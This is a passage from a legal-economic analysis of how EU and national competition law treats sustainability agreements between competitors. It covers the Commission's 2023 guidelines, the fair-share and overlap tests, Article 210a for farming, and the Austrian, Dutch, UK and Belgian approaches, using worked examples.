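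The buyers spend €270,000 more a year on the tins they still buy, and they go without another 20,000 tins. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much they and everyone else value the cleaner paint. In the model, even consumers can gain on balance if the products are close substitutes and sustainability is cheap to provide.

This is a weak argument for green cartels. Alder and Birch would earn €315,000 each if they fixed prices and also agreed to keep the old formula, so they have an incentive to extend their agreement to the formula. To get the benefit, an authority would have to permit price-fixing, a standard example of a restriction by object, while forbidding cooperation on sustainability. That is nearly the opposite of what supporters of sustainability agreements propose.

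### How a green label can hide a price rise

Schinkel and Treuren take the objection further in *Green Antitrust: Friendly Fire in the Fight against Climate Change* (2021). They worry that firms will offer only the smallest environmental improvement that an authority will accept as justification for higher prices.

Alder and Birch could tell an authority that neither can afford the €60,000 formula alone, and ask to adopt it together with a surcharge of €1 a tin. If they sell as much paint as before, the formula costs them 60 cents a tin and they keep the other 40. But under competition both would have adopted it without a surcharge. With the agreement, each therefore earns €240,000 instead of €140,000, buyers pay €200,000 a year more, and the environment gains nothing. The authority would have trouble noticing this, because the cleaner paint is real, the firms know their own costs best, and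 nobody can observe what they would have done without the agreement.

A generous reading of the fair-share condition makes this easier. In the wood-stain example, the cleaner river was worth €5 million a year and buyers bought a million tins. If the whole benefit counts, the makers could raise the price by almost €5 a tin and the benefit would still exceed the cost to buyers, even if the new solvent adds only €1 a tin to the makers' costs. The indispensability condition should prevent this, but only if the authority can find out what the solvent costs. Under the strict reading, buyers must themselves gain as much as they lose, which limits the surcharge even if the authority doesn't know the makers' costs. This is probably the best practical argument for the strict reading, though that reading also blocks the honest version of the agreement.

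### The replies

The analysis so far assumes that some buyers prefer the cleaner product. If no buyer cares about the formula, a firm that adopts it alone loses €60,000 a year. Competition then produces no cleaner paint, so an agreement can't reduce investment in it. Dolmans, a competition lawyer, uses this first-mover disadvantage in *Sustainable Competition Policy* (2020) to argue that authorities should allow more agreements. He also appeals to the principle that the polluter should pay. On that view, buyers of a dirty product have been paying too little, and competition law need not compensate them fully when the price starts to reflect the damage.

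He is right that the model of Schinkel and Spiegel does not cover such markets. But if buyers don't care and each firm merely passes on its costs, Alder and Birch gain nothing from an agreement, so why would they sign one? They could have respectable reasons. Campaigners may be attacking them, as Wakker Dier attacked the Dutch supermarkets, or they may expect a stricter law, or their owners may want to pollute less. Some of the washing machine makers stood to gain because they had already moved to efficient models. The remaining possibility is that the firms expect to raise prices by more than their costs rise. If an authority accepts that firms face a first-mover disadvantage, it should at least ask which of these explanations applies.

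Another reply is that consumers who will not pay for benefits to other people when they shop may still want those benefits. Inderst and Thomas argue in *Reflective Willingness to Pay* (2021) that an authority should also consider what consumers would pay for sustainability if they had time and information to think about it. Some people may also be willing to pay only if others do, in which case a common standard gives them something they can't get individually.

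This is a serious argument, but it is hard to apply. When shoppers say they would pay far more than they do in the shop, as they did with Better Life chicken, an authority has to choose whether to rely on what they say or what they buy, and that choice largely decides whether an agreement passes. If consumers don't care even after reflection, no survey will help justify the agreement. It then has to rest on benefits to other people, and it is again unclear why the firms should be the ones to impose the cost.

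Holmes, a member of the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal, stresses urgency in *Climate Change, Sustainability, and Competition Law* (2020). He argues that legislation would often be better than a private agreement, but that governments act slowly and greenhouse gases accumulate in the meantime. The history of car recycling supports his point about slow governments. The EU's directive on car recycling dates from September 2000, and the EU only adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1738* (2026), which repeals it and sets new circularity requirements for the design of cars, in July 2026.

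The same history also shows the danger of such cooperation. For 15 of those years the makers cooperated to avoid competing on recycling, and the note from the meeting that Opel attended suggests that some of them also wanted to avoid stricter targets. Legislators often learn what is technically possible from the firm that does best. If the firms agree that none will outperform the others, legislation may be delayed further. Schinkel and Treuren add that private agreements give governments an excuse to postpone legislation. This risk presumably varies, since a temporary agreement that ends when a law takes effect is less likely to replace the law than one without an end date.

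### Does competition law deter worthwhile agreements?

The case for more lenient rules assumes that firms are giving up useful agreements for fear of fines. Most of the evidence comes from the firms themselves. In *Competition Law Needs to Cooperate* (2020), a survey by the law firm Linklaters, many companies reported dropping sustainability projects because of the legal risk. At least some of these reports are very likely true. But companies have an interest in looser rules, law firms sell advice on the rules, and a survey can't establish whether the abandoned projects would have done any good or whether they were unlawful.

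Munich Re, a reinsurer, left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2023, citing antitrust risks, and several other large insurers left soon afterwards. These departures are better evidence than a survey answer because the companies gave something up by leaving. They are weak evidence about Article 101, though, because the alliance was under political and legal pressure in the United States at the time.

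ACM's promise not to fine firms that followed its draft guidelines gives a rough test of whether fear of fines had been holding back many valuable agreements. If it had, one would expect the promise to bring out a good number of proposals that needed the more generous rules. Yet Kuipers and colleagues observed that most of the initiatives ACM saw could be assessed under existing law. This is evidence against a large backlog, but it isn't decisive, because the promise bound only ACM.

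Fear of competition law also affects harmful agreements, but it doesn't always stop them. The CMA found that in 2010 ACEA decided not to formally approve the ELV Charta because it "may create problems in the context of antitrust considerations". The car makers nevertheless continued their cartel, following the Charta for another seven years.

Measuring the harm from deterrence would require knowing which agreements firms abandoned and what happened to the environment afterwards. The Chicken of Tomorrow is one of the few cases where both are known, and the supermarkets in that case improved their chicken without the agreement.

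## The Commission's 2023 guidelines and later letters

The Commission adopted new guidelines on agreements between competitors on 1 June 2023, including the sustainability chapter that ACM took as its model that October. The 2011 guidelines had no such chapter, though the version before them did. Murray (2023) recalls in *Setting A Standard for Sustainability Guidance?* that only a few years earlier the Commission had seemed to prefer the status quo and had promoted strong competition as the best way to get sustainable products.

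The European Commission cannot depart from its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) in a particular case without good reason. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and the Commission acknowledges in the opening chapter that the Court may interpret Article 101 differently. National courts may also interpret it differently. A firm that follows the guidelines is therefore fairly safe from a Commission fine, but less safe from a customer who sues for damages.

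### A broad definition and a secondary role

The Commission describes sustainable development as society's ability to use today's resources without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs. It covers economic, environmental and social development, and social development includes labour and human rights. The Commission's open-ended list of examples includes climate change, pollution, living incomes, resilient infrastructure, food waste, healthy food and animal welfare.

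The guidelines cover much more than the environmental damage for which ACM had proposed its generous reading of the fair share. The same test applies to agreements on chicken welfare and on river pollution. But calling something a sustainability agreement gives firms very little advantage by itself, because such agreements are not a separate legal category. A joint project to develop cleaner technology, for example, is first a research agreement, and it can benefit from the regulation that exempts many research agreements as a group.

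The Commission gives private agreements a secondary role, for problems that regulation has not solved. Competition already encourages firms to innovate and use resources well, and where buyers and producers ignore the harm they do to others, the main remedy is public policy and regulation. Colangelo (2024), in *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements*, places the chapter in a larger debate about whether competition law should further non-economic objectives or keep to its traditional concern with consumer welfare, as the Commission mostly did.

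### Paragraph 521 and *Wouters*

Paragraph 521 contains the chapter's only reference to *Wouters*. The Commission first defines a sustainability agreement as any agreement between competitors that pursues a sustainability objective, whatever form the cooperation takes. It then states that agreements restricting competition cannot escape the prohibition "simply by referring to a sustainability objective".

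In a footnote to that sentence, the European Commission acknowledges the Court's case law, under which a restriction may fall outside Article 101(1) if it is inherent in pursuing a legitimate objective and proportionate to that objective. It cites *Wouters*, *Meca-Medina* and *Albany*, a 1999 judgment about a pension fund that employers and workers created by collective agreement.

Paragraph 521 is worded more narrowly than a general refusal to apply *Wouters* to sustainability agreements, though practitioners often read it as one. Crowell & Moring's client note *It's Not Easy Being Green* lists the sentence about escaping the prohibition first among its key points. The word "simply" excludes firms that only name a good cause, but not firms that go through the whole test and prove that their restriction is inherent, necessary and proportionate. It would also be strange for the Commission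 to add the footnote if it thought the case law had no bearing on these agreements.

The rest of the guidelines supports the practitioners better. Immediately after paragraph 521, the Commission refers restrictive agreements to Article 101(3). None of its five worked examples uses *Wouters*, although one closely resembles the CECED agreement on washing machines. The Commission has therefore declined to use the exception but has not denied that it could apply, which is close to ACM's position in 2021. Firms cannot quote the Commission in support of a *Wouters* defence, although paragraph 521 does not rule one out.

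The footnote also refers back to the section on ancillary restraints, and this may worry firms more than the sentence about escaping the prohibition. In that section the Commission asks whether the wider cooperation would be impossible without the restriction, not just more difficult or less profitable. A first-mover disadvantage usually makes a cleaner product less profitable, not impossible, so firms would rarely pass if the Commission applied this standard to environmental aims. The Court's test in *ROGON* is easier to meet, because the question there is whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. The cross-reference suggests that the Commission sees the two tests as closely related, though it doesn't prove that the Commission would merge them.

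### A green aim and the object of an agreement

The Commission was more generous about restrictions by object. If firms substantiate that their main aim is sustainability, and this creates reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by its nature, the authority has to assess the agreement's effects. A system for monitoring compliance helps show that the aim is genuine. The rule does not protect agreements that disguise price-fixing, market-sharing, or limits on output or innovation. In slides, the Commission's competition department described the question as whether the sustainability aim is genuine or a cover-up.

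The washing machine example suggests how much this could change. In 2000 the Commission classed CECED's phase-out as a restriction by object. In the 2023 example, all the makers agree to drop machines in classes F to H, about 35% of sales, on a new scale from A to H. The Commission does not call this agreement a restriction by object. It expects appreciable negative effects, which would bring the agreement under Article 101(1), but finds it likely to qualify for exemption. The remaining machines cost at least €40–70 more, but the average buyer recovers this within one to two years and almost everyone does within four, while the machines last at least five.

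This classification would also help firms that want to rely on *Wouters*, because the Court has since held that the exception does not cover restrictions by object. But the rule on reasonable doubt is hard to reconcile with *Tondela*, because a green aim is neutral for competition and so not decisive at this stage. The Commission bases its rule on an analogy with a 2020 judgment on agreements between drug makers, but the Court was discussing pro-competitive effects in that case. A national court that follows *Tondela* might find a restriction by object where the Commission would have looked at effects.

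### Agreements outside the prohibition

Agreements that do not harm competition on price, quantity, quality, choice or innovation fall outside Article 101(1). Competitors may run a joint campaign about the environmental impact of what people buy, provided they do not jointly advertise particular products. They may agree on internal matters, such as eliminating single-use plastics in their offices. They may also build a database showing which suppliers pay living wages, as long as the agreement does not require anyone to buy from those suppliers or avoid the others. The database should not reveal which suppliers each firm currently uses.

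Paragraph 528 goes further by covering agreements that can take products off the market. Competitors may agree to comply with a binding international treaty that a signatory state has not fully implemented or enforced. Compliance must be the agreement's sole aim, the treaty's requirements must be sufficiently precise, and the agreement must oblige the firms, their suppliers or their distributors to comply. Examples include bans on child labour, on logging certain tropical wood and on using certain pollutants.

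If a treaty banned the solvent in the wood stain and the state did not enforce the ban, the makers could agree to stop using it without anyone having to calculate who gains. The Commission treats such an agreement as harmless to competition, which is hard to believe when it removes a cheap solvent from every tin. As with ACM's example of illegal logging, the better explanation is probably that this kind of competition does not deserve protection.

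The category covers treaties, not ordinary EU or national law. Firms also cannot easily defend a restrictive agreement as a way to obey EU or national law. The Commission considers such an agreement not indispensable, because the legislator has already required each firm to comply individually. ACM's 2023 policy of not pursuing agreements on unenforced Dutch and European rules partly fills this gap, but only in the Netherlands.

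### The soft safe harbour

Many sustainability agreements set a common standard, such as more space for animals or less packaging. The European Commission considers such a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets all six of these conditions:

1. The procedure for developing the standard is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
2. Firms that do not want to participate have no direct or indirect obligation to comply.
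3. The standard may bind those who do participate, but they remain free to do better.
4. The firms exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard objectively requires.
5. Everyone has effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, including any label, and firms can join later.
6. Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants together hold no more than 20% of every market it affects.

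The first and fifth conditions stop established firms from using a standard to shut out rivals, and the second lets outsiders continue to sell any product that the law allows. The third keeps a minimum from becoming a ceiling like the car makers'. (The Commission cites its AdBlue decision when it classes agreements to limit technology to the legal minimum as restrictions by object. It says the same of agreements on how to pass the cost of a standard on to customers.)

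The sixth condition is the hardest for ambitious agreements to meet. Neither the Chicken of Tomorrow nor the wood-stain agreement would qualify, because each covers all or nearly all of its market and makes the product noticeably more expensive.

Two of the Commission's examples describe agreements that qualify. In the first, all the makers of breakfast cereal agree to cut excess packaging from around 15% to at most 3%, and the wholesale price falls by about 0.5%. In the second, fruit traders with market shares of 12–20% create a fair-trade label. The labelled fruit costs more, but the traders also sell other fruit, and shoppers have plenty of alternatives.

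So the safe harbour suits cheap improvements made by a whole industry or expensive ones made by a small part of it. But a small group may achieve little. The Commission points out that if only two of ten washing machine makers drop their most polluting models, customers can buy such models from the other eight.

A standard that fails a condition is not presumed unlawful, but the authority has to examine it individually. The safe harbour is "soft" because an authority may still intervene against a standard that meets all the conditions if, for example, several standards together raise prices.

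Agreements that limit the participants' output of the products concerned do not count as standards. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a standard may phase out plastics or fossil fuels, since phasing out a product means ceasing to produce it. Presumably the Commission means to exclude only limits on a product's total supply. On that reading, washing machine makers who replace bad models with better ones have set a standard, while the Dutch electricity producers who planned to close coal plants had agreed to limit output.

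### When the Commission thinks an agreement is necessary

Outside the safe harbour, a restrictive agreement needs an exemption under Article 101(3). The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because cleaner technology and better products count as efficiencies if the firms can substantiate them. Indispensability is harder to show, because the Commission generally expects each firm to compete on its own for buyers who want sustainable products. An agreement may still be indispensable to reach the goal faster or at lower cost.

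The Commission accepts the first-mover disadvantage as a reason to cooperate, but its example is unusual. One company pays to make buyers aware of a new sustainable product, and competitors then sell their own versions without paying for the launch. Cooperation may solve this copying problem in "an initial phase". In the more familiar version, the first mover loses sales to a cheaper and dirtier product. The Commission comes closer to that problem when it discusses collective benefits, where it accepts that an agreement to phase out a polluting technology may be necessary if consumers won't pay more for a green one.

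The agreement must also preserve some competition. It may cover a whole industry if the firms still compete vigorously on at least one important feature, such as price. The Commission even allows competition to disappear for a limited period if this does not affect how it develops afterwards. In its example, competitors temporarily limit production of one version of a product while they introduce a sustainable substitute.

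### Three kinds of benefit

When assessing whether consumers receive a fair share, the European Commission counts only benefits that reach the product's direct or indirect customers. These customers, as a group, must end up no worse off. The firms may combine three kinds of benefit to show this.

**Individual use value** comes from using the product. Organic vegetables may taste better, a concentrated detergent in a smaller bottle may cost less, and an efficient washing machine lowers electricity bills.

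**Individual non-use value** comes from knowing that the product does less harm to others. Someone may choose a washing liquid because it pollutes water less, even if it cleans no better. Firms can measure this value by asking what consumers would pay, as ACM did for chicken. The Commission warns that survey answers may overstate or understate what people want. It wants surveys to account for social norms and what respondents expect others to do, which was one of the unresolved problems in the chicken study.

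**Collective benefits** go to a wider part of society, whether or not buyers value them. The firms must describe the benefit, provide evidence for it and identify who receives it. They must show that the product's consumers substantially overlap with the beneficiaries or are part of that group. They must also show that the consumers' share of the benefit, together with any individual benefits, outweighs their loss.

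### Why the overlap decides the result

The Commission illustrates the requirement with fuel and cotton, but gives no figures. Suppose fuel companies in a country of 10 million people agree to sell only cleaner fuel. Drivers pay €100 million more a year, and the cleaner air is worth €150 million a year, or €15 to each inhabitant. Clothing companies make a similar agreement on sustainable cotton. It costs buyers the same and has the same total benefit, but the benefit goes to people near the cotton fields abroad.

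| Agreement | Cost to buyers | Total benefit | Benefit that reaches buyers | Result for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner fuel, 8 million drivers | €100 million | €150 million | €120 million | +€20 million |
| Cleaner fuel, 5 million drivers | €100 million | €150 million | €75 million | −€25 million |
| Sustainable cotton | €100 million | €150 million | almost none | about −€100 million |

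Each agreement brings society a net gain of €50 million, but only the first meets the fair-share condition. With 8 million drivers, the people who pay for the cleaner fuel are largely the people who breathe the cleaner air. The second agreement fails even though every driver benefits, because the drivers' share of the benefit is smaller than their loss. The clothing agreement fails because the buyers pay for a benefit that others receive.

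The Commission derives this rule from cases in which benefits in one market could make up for harm in a related market if substantially the same consumers were affected in both. The rule therefore has a basis in the case law, but it is a clear retreat from the Commission's reasoning in the CECED decision.

The wood-stain makers can at least combine benefits. Their buyers lose €1 a tin and gain 10 cents from a cleaner river. If a sound survey found that buyers would pay an extra 90 cents on average for a stain that spares the river, the makers would meet the condition. They would have to avoid counting the same benefit twice, because a buyer who lives by the river may already have included her own cleaner water in her answer.

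Climate agreements face two further difficulties. Like ACM in the coal case, the Commission sees no net benefit in cutting emissions under the EU's carbon cap unless the number of allowances also falls. The second difficulty is that much of the benefit of a stable climate will come later. Future benefits count only if they reach the product's consumers, and the firms must discount them. At an annual rate of 3%, a benefit of €100 million in ten years is worth about €74 million today. The definition of sustainable development refers to future generations, but benefits to people not yet born hardly count beyond what today's buyers are willing to pay for them.

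### The case for a more generous test

Critics had raised the problem of overlap before the Commission adopted the chapter. PYMNTS's *The EU's Draft Horizontal Guidelines* called the March 2022 draft a major step forward in many respects, but objected that its approach to the fair share would exclude benefits in markets that do not substantially overlap. The Commission kept the overlap requirement in the final text.

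The cotton example best supports the critics. The benefit is real and larger than the cost, and the people who receive it may well be poorer than the people who pay. The usual replies are that firms should not choose whom their customers must subsidise, and that a generous test makes it easier to disguise a price rise as a sustainability measure. Both are reasonable, but neither explains why the Commission accepts a few distant benefits when they come at a low price.

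The guidelines give an example about clothing. Companies with 85% of EU sales agree to sell only clothes whose makers earn at least a minimum wage, and wages rise by 20%. Wages are about 30% of the local cost of making a cotton shirt, so its factory price rises by at most 6%. The companies add a margin of 200–300%, so the price they charge rises by at most 1.5–2%. Studies in the example find no significant price rise, and the Commission concludes that the agreement falls outside Article 101(1). It therefore doesn't need to ask whether European shoppers benefit from higher wages abroad. The overlap requirement matters only for agreements that cost buyers a noticeable amount, so the critics' objection applies to fewer agreements but remains unanswered.

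Bellis adds that some companies publicly say the guidelines discourage them from considering any cooperation with competitors on sustainability. He attributes this to mixed signals from the Commission, which encourages green cooperation but applies a demanding test to it. The companies have an interest in saying so, but the signals are mixed, because the guidelines list many worthy objectives and then exclude most of the benefits from the assessment.

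### The letters of July 2025

Firms can also ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter on a novel or unresolved question about an individual agreement, under a notice that it revised in 2022. The Commission issued the first two letters under the revised notice on 9 July 2025.

One concerned ports. A&L Goodbody's *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025) describes how APM Terminals, part of the Maersk Group, asked about a plan that it and several other European port operators had proposed in December 2024. They wanted to cooperate in buying battery-electric straddle and shuttle carriers, the vehicles that move containers around a terminal. Many of these vehicles still run on diesel. Electric ones cost more upfront, and one supplier's charging equipment may not work with another's vehicles. The operators therefore planned to pool part of their future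 demand and agree on minimum technical specifications.

The Commission had no objection, provided that each operator remains able to buy independently, the operators cap the demand they pool, and they exchange sensitive information only where strictly necessary (Claude, Fearns and colleagues, 2025, *Is Coordination Between Competitors Sustainable Under EU Antitrust Law?*). The Commission published the text of the letter on 3 September 2025, according to MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025).

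The other letter concerned the Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group, through which car companies would jointly negotiate licences for standard essential patents. A company cannot follow a technical standard, such as one for mobile communication, without using these patents. The Commission found neither a restriction by object nor likely anticompetitive effects. The group must stay open to other automotive companies, patent holders must be free not to negotiate with it, and its members may exchange only the information that the negotiations require.

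Arnold & Porter's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025) treats both plans as agreements designed to deliver sustainability benefits. That seems to fit the port operators, who agreed on cleaner equipment, but seems too generous to the patent group. Claude and colleagues report that the Commission expects cheaper and simpler licensing of digital technology to help reduce emissions, but that effect is indirect, and the companies would have had the same reason to negotiate together if all their cars ran on diesel.

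Even the ports letter settles few of the disputed questions. The operators buy the vehicles themselves, and cooperation may well make those vehicles cheaper. Nobody has to pay more to benefit people who buy nothing from the ports, so the Commission did not have to decide how far collective benefits can justify a price rise. In the guidelines, it promised more advice on measuring such benefits once it had enough experience of concrete cases, but these two letters can have added very little to that experience.

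### How much firms have used the route

The Commission has issued only two guidance letters in nearly three years. Companies have been able to ask for guidance since 2004, but A&L Goodbody count only two earlier letters, both from 2020 and both about cooperation in health care during the pandemic. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* does not count those, and calls the July 2025 letters the first formal use of the notice.

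Firms have some good reasons not to ask. A letter does not bind courts and gives no immunity. Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* points out that the Commission, unlike ACM, does not promise not to fine initiatives it has informally approved. The port operators waited about seven months for their answer, which A&L Goodbody consider reasonably prompt. Firms can also seek guidance from national authorities in countries such as France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The low number could equally mean that few firms have plans that are both worthwhile and legally difficult, which would fit what Kuipers and colleagues observed in the Netherlands.

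National authorities have begun to adopt the Commission's approach. The Belgian Competition Authority has published guidelines that A&O Shearman's *New Belgian antitrust guidelines on sustainability agreements* (2026) describes as largely based on the Commission's, with some new elements. This makes uneven enforcement less likely, but firms whose customers pay for a benefit to others will also find fewer authorities willing to read the fair share condition more generously than the Commission does.

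## Exemptions made by lawmakers

Firms relying on *Wouters* have to persuade a court that the exception covers environmental aims, while those relying on Article 101(3) have to show that their customers end up no worse off. A legislature can remove either obstacle. The EU did so for farming in 2021, and Austria relaxed the fair-share condition in its national law the same year. The Dutch government wanted to turn agreements between firms into public rules.

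### Article 210a and farming

Farming was the easiest sector to start with, because the EU's legislators can decide how far Article 101 applies to it. Under Article 42 TFEU, competition law applies to agricultural production and trade only through regulations adopted under the Common Agricultural Policy, as White & Case's *New guidelines cooperation agri food sector show more pragmatic approach* explains. The European Parliament and Council used this power in *Regulation (EU) 2021/2117* (2021), which added Article 210a to the regulation on agricultural markets. An agreement that meets the article's conditions falls outside Article 101(1), so the parties don't need an exemption under Article 101(3).

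The Commission published guidelines on the new article in 2023. The law firm Covington lists the six conditions they contain:

1. At least one of the parties is a producer. Processors, traders and retailers may join, but they cannot use the article without a farmer.
2. The agreement concerns the production of, or trade in, agricultural products.
3. It pursues one or more specific sustainability objectives. The original list covered the environment, pesticides and antimicrobial resistance, and animal health and welfare.
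4. It sets a standard higher than EU or national law requires.
5. It restricts competition, since otherwise it would not need the article.
6. The restriction is indispensable to reaching the standard.

Under the fourth condition, farmers must promise to do more than the law already requires. In other industries, by contrast, one of the safest agreements is a promise to comply with a binding treaty that a state has failed to enforce.

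To prove indispensability, the parties must explain why they could not reach the standard by acting alone and why a milder restriction would not work. A restriction can stop being indispensable over time. Covington describes a German scheme, Initiative Tierwohl, which paid farmers extra for pork and poultry raised to higher welfare standards. The German competition authority approved it in March 2022 under the ordinary competition rules, which also require indispensability. The authority later considered that the scheme had established itself and no longer needed the payment from 2024, so the scheme switched to non-binding recommendations.

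None of the six conditions requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. BEUC (2023), the European consumer organisation, objected that the burden of the transition "must not fall on consumers alone" and warned of unjustified price increases and greenwashing. The legislators' main safeguard is that a national competition authority can order the parties to change or end an agreement. It can do so if this is necessary to keep competition from disappearing, or if the agreement endangers the aims of the Common Agricultural Policy, which include reasonable prices for consumers. The Commission has the same power over agreements that cover more than one member state. These orders apply only to the future.

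This protects consumers less than the fair-share condition does. A price can be reasonable even if buyers get nothing in return for an increase. The authority also has to take the initiative, whereas under Article 101(3) the firms must prove that buyers do not lose.

If Article 210a had existed in 2015, the Chicken of Tomorrow would probably have met most of its conditions. Farmers took part, the main subject was animal welfare, and the standard was higher than the law required. Under the article, it would not have mattered that the agreement cost shoppers more than it was worth to them. The case would have depended on whether the agreement was indispensable, which is doubtful because the supermarkets improved their chicken without it.

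### Guide prices for French wine

Producers can ask the Commission for an opinion on whether their agreement meets the conditions, and it has four months to reply (Slaughter and May, *EC issues first opinion on the compatibility of a sustainability agreement*). The Commission issued its first opinion on 15 July 2025 (European Commission, *Commission publishes its first opinion on the compatibility of a sustainability agreement*, 2025). The body for Pays d'Oc wines, from the south of France, had applied for it on 25 March (Vitisphere, *Pays d’Oc to set indicative prices for its organic and HVE-certified wines*, 2025).

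Producers and buyers wanted to publish guide prices for bulk wine made to one of two standards, organic or "high environmental value". Under the terms described in Clark Hill's *French wine sustainability agreement approved*, the guide price covers the cost of producing to the standard plus a margin of up to 20% of that cost. The parties set prices once a year for six grape varieties, and the agreement lasts two years. They said they wanted the agreement because oversupply and price-conscious shoppers were making sustainable production unprofitable, so growers might abandon it.

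The Commission found that the agreement met all the conditions. Galli and Santoni report that the Commission considered guide prices the least restrictive way to let growers keep meeting the standards while inflation raised their costs.

In most other industries, competitors who agreed on a price that included a profit margin would risk a finding of restriction by object, to which the *Wouters* exception does not apply. Article 210a therefore allows a kind of agreement that the exception excludes. Wolters Kluwer's *New EU Antitrust Regime for Agricultural Cooperation* calls the article's approach "radically different, and arguably better" than the Commission's general one.

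The environmental benefit of this agreement is less clear. The guide price is voluntary, which presumably helped the agreement to be accepted as the mildest option, but it also means growers may get no more for their wine than before. Vinetur's *Pays d'Oc sets bulk wine price guidelines* quotes an organic grower, Marc Benin, who doubts that buyers will listen to arguments about yields or costs. The organic scheme sets different prices for yields of 45, 55 and 75 hectolitres per hectare, but Benin thinks quality affects the price more than yield does.

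A German case suggests where the exemption ends. Galli and Santoni report that in March 2022 the German competition authority refused to exempt an agreement in the dairy sector because adequate farm incomes did not directly contribute to environmental protection, lower pesticide use or animal welfare. The French agreement also aims to raise incomes, but only for wine that meets one of the two standards.

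According to BILL, a legislative alert service, a 2026 regulation adds sustainability objectives to Article 210a and allows the Commission to give opinions on them. CSQA's *Agri-food supply chain* reports that the regulation entered into force on 18 August. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Strengthening of the position of farmers in the food supply chain* (2026) are mostly about farmers' costs, incomes and bargaining power, and also mention the farmers' protests. Legislators who control the list of aims can add to it for reasons that have little to do with the environment.

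### Austria's presumption

Austria changed only the condition that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. Since 2021, § 2(1) of its Cartel Act has deemed this condition met if the benefits "contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy". Firms must still prove the benefits, show that the restriction is indispensable and leave some competition in place.

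In its 2022 guidelines, the Austrian competition authority counts climate protection, the circular economy, biodiversity and responsible use of natural resources as ecological benefits, but excludes social aims. Galli and Santoni explain that benefits count even if they arise in other markets or outside Austria.

On this reading, the sustainable cotton agreement in the earlier example would meet the fair-share condition, although almost all of its benefits go to people abroad. The wood-stain makers might meet it too, because their customers' net loss of €900,000 would no longer matter. But they would have to argue that one cleaner river contributes substantially to a sustainable economy, and the statute does not define "substantially".

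The difficulty is that Austria can change only its own law. Article 3 of Regulation 1/2003 limits this in two ways if an agreement may affect trade between member states:

- An authority or court that applies national competition law to the agreement must also apply Article 101. If Article 101 prohibits the agreement, a national exemption cannot save it, because EU law takes precedence.
- National law may not prohibit an agreement that Article 101 allows.

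The Austrian presumption, under which ecological benefits anywhere in the world count, is therefore decisive only for agreements too local to affect trade between member states. Few important agreements are that local, and a clothing agreement hardly ever would be. In *Wouters* the Court held that an agreement covering the whole of a member state by its very nature reinforces the division of markets along national lines, which is normally enough to affect trade.

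Galli and Santoni suggest that the clause could cover agreements affecting the whole internal market. That is hard to reconcile with the limit in Regulation 1/2003, which they themselves describe.

The conflict would disappear if EU law became equally permissive. In May 2025, in the case about FIFA's rules for agents, Advocate General Emiliou argued that non-economic benefits can count under Article 101(3) if they have tangible positive effects on the relevant markets or closely connected ones. He also suggested that "consumer" might include "anyone exposed to the relevant economic activity", which would seem to cover people who live along the river. But his opinion does not bind the Court or change the Commission's guidelines.

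Greece's exemption covers a broader range of aims than Austria's but has less legal force. Since 2022, the Greek competition authority has been able to issue a non-binding "No-Action Letter" for a restrictive practice that serves any public interest. In the letter, the authority states that it will not act as long as the facts stay the same. Like the Austrian parliament, the authority cannot change Article 101.

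### The Dutch plan to make agreements law

The Dutch bill on room for sustainability initiatives would have avoided this problem by replacing the agreement with a rule. Firms would propose a standard, and a minister could make it binding on the whole sector. A binding rule removes the first-mover disadvantage because it applies to every rival. It also lets the public hold a minister responsible for the higher price.

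But a state cannot make a cartel lawful by approving it. The Treaties require member states not to deprive Article 101 of its effect. A state breaches this duty if it requires or encourages firms to make prohibited agreements, reinforces the effects of such agreements, or leaves economic regulation to the firms themselves. In *Wouters*, the Court similarly distinguished state measures from the rules a profession makes for itself.

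The minister would therefore have to judge each proposal independently, with real freedom to change or reject it. Suppose supermarkets propose a minimum standard for chicken. A minister who investigates the costs, hears farmers and consumers, and writes her own rule has probably legislated. If she approves what the supermarkets have already agreed, she reinforces their agreement. Her own rule would still have to respect the free movement of goods if it kept out chicken lawfully produced in Belgium. The supermarkets could discuss what to propose, but they could not start applying the standard together while they waited for her decision.

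The bill had not become law when ACM adopted its Policy Rule in October 2023, so Dutch firms could rely only on ACM's promise not to enforce. The bill's special procedure would save little time, because a minister who does everything EU law requires has already done most of the work of ordinary regulation.

### British and Belgian guidance

The United Kingdom has not been bound by these limits since it left the EU, but it issued guidance instead of passing a statute. The CMA's 2023 guidance covers environmental agreements but not social aims. Normally, the benefits must go to British consumers in the affected market, or in related markets with substantially the same consumers. For an agreement that contributes exclusively to combating climate change, the CMA counts the benefits to all British consumers.

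In the fuel example with 5 million drivers, the agreement failed the condition because the drivers' €75 million share of the benefit did not cover the €100 million they paid. If the whole benefit came from lower carbon emissions, the CMA's approach would count all €150 million and the agreement would meet the condition. The agreement in the example would still fail because its benefit was cleaner air.

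Belgium's guidelines of 2 April 2026 stay much closer to the Commission's. Galli and Santoni identify several differences:

- Firms may agree to comply with binding national or European rules that the authorities have not fully implemented or enforced, and not only with international treaties.
- The people who benefit may be a larger group than the buyers, as long as the group includes all the buyers who are harmed.
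- If the restriction is minimal and the gains are clearly greater, the firms need not calculate the gains precisely.
- The authority will not open proceedings against firms that disclosed their agreement openly and followed its advice.

The second point is of limited help, because the buyers' share of the benefit must still outweigh their loss. The Belgian competition authority has also given weight to social aims. In 2023 it accepted a plan to close the gap between actual and living wages in the banana trade, after the participants promised not to set minimum prices.

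| Regime | Legal form | Aims covered | Whose benefits count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 210a | EU regulation | Listed aims in farming | No fair-share test |
| Austria | National statute | Environment | Anyone, if the ecological benefit is substantial |
| United Kingdom | Guidance | Environment | Buyers, or all British consumers for climate agreements |
| Belgium | Guidance | Environmental, social and economic | Buyers, who may belong to a larger group |

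### What a statute adds to *Wouters*

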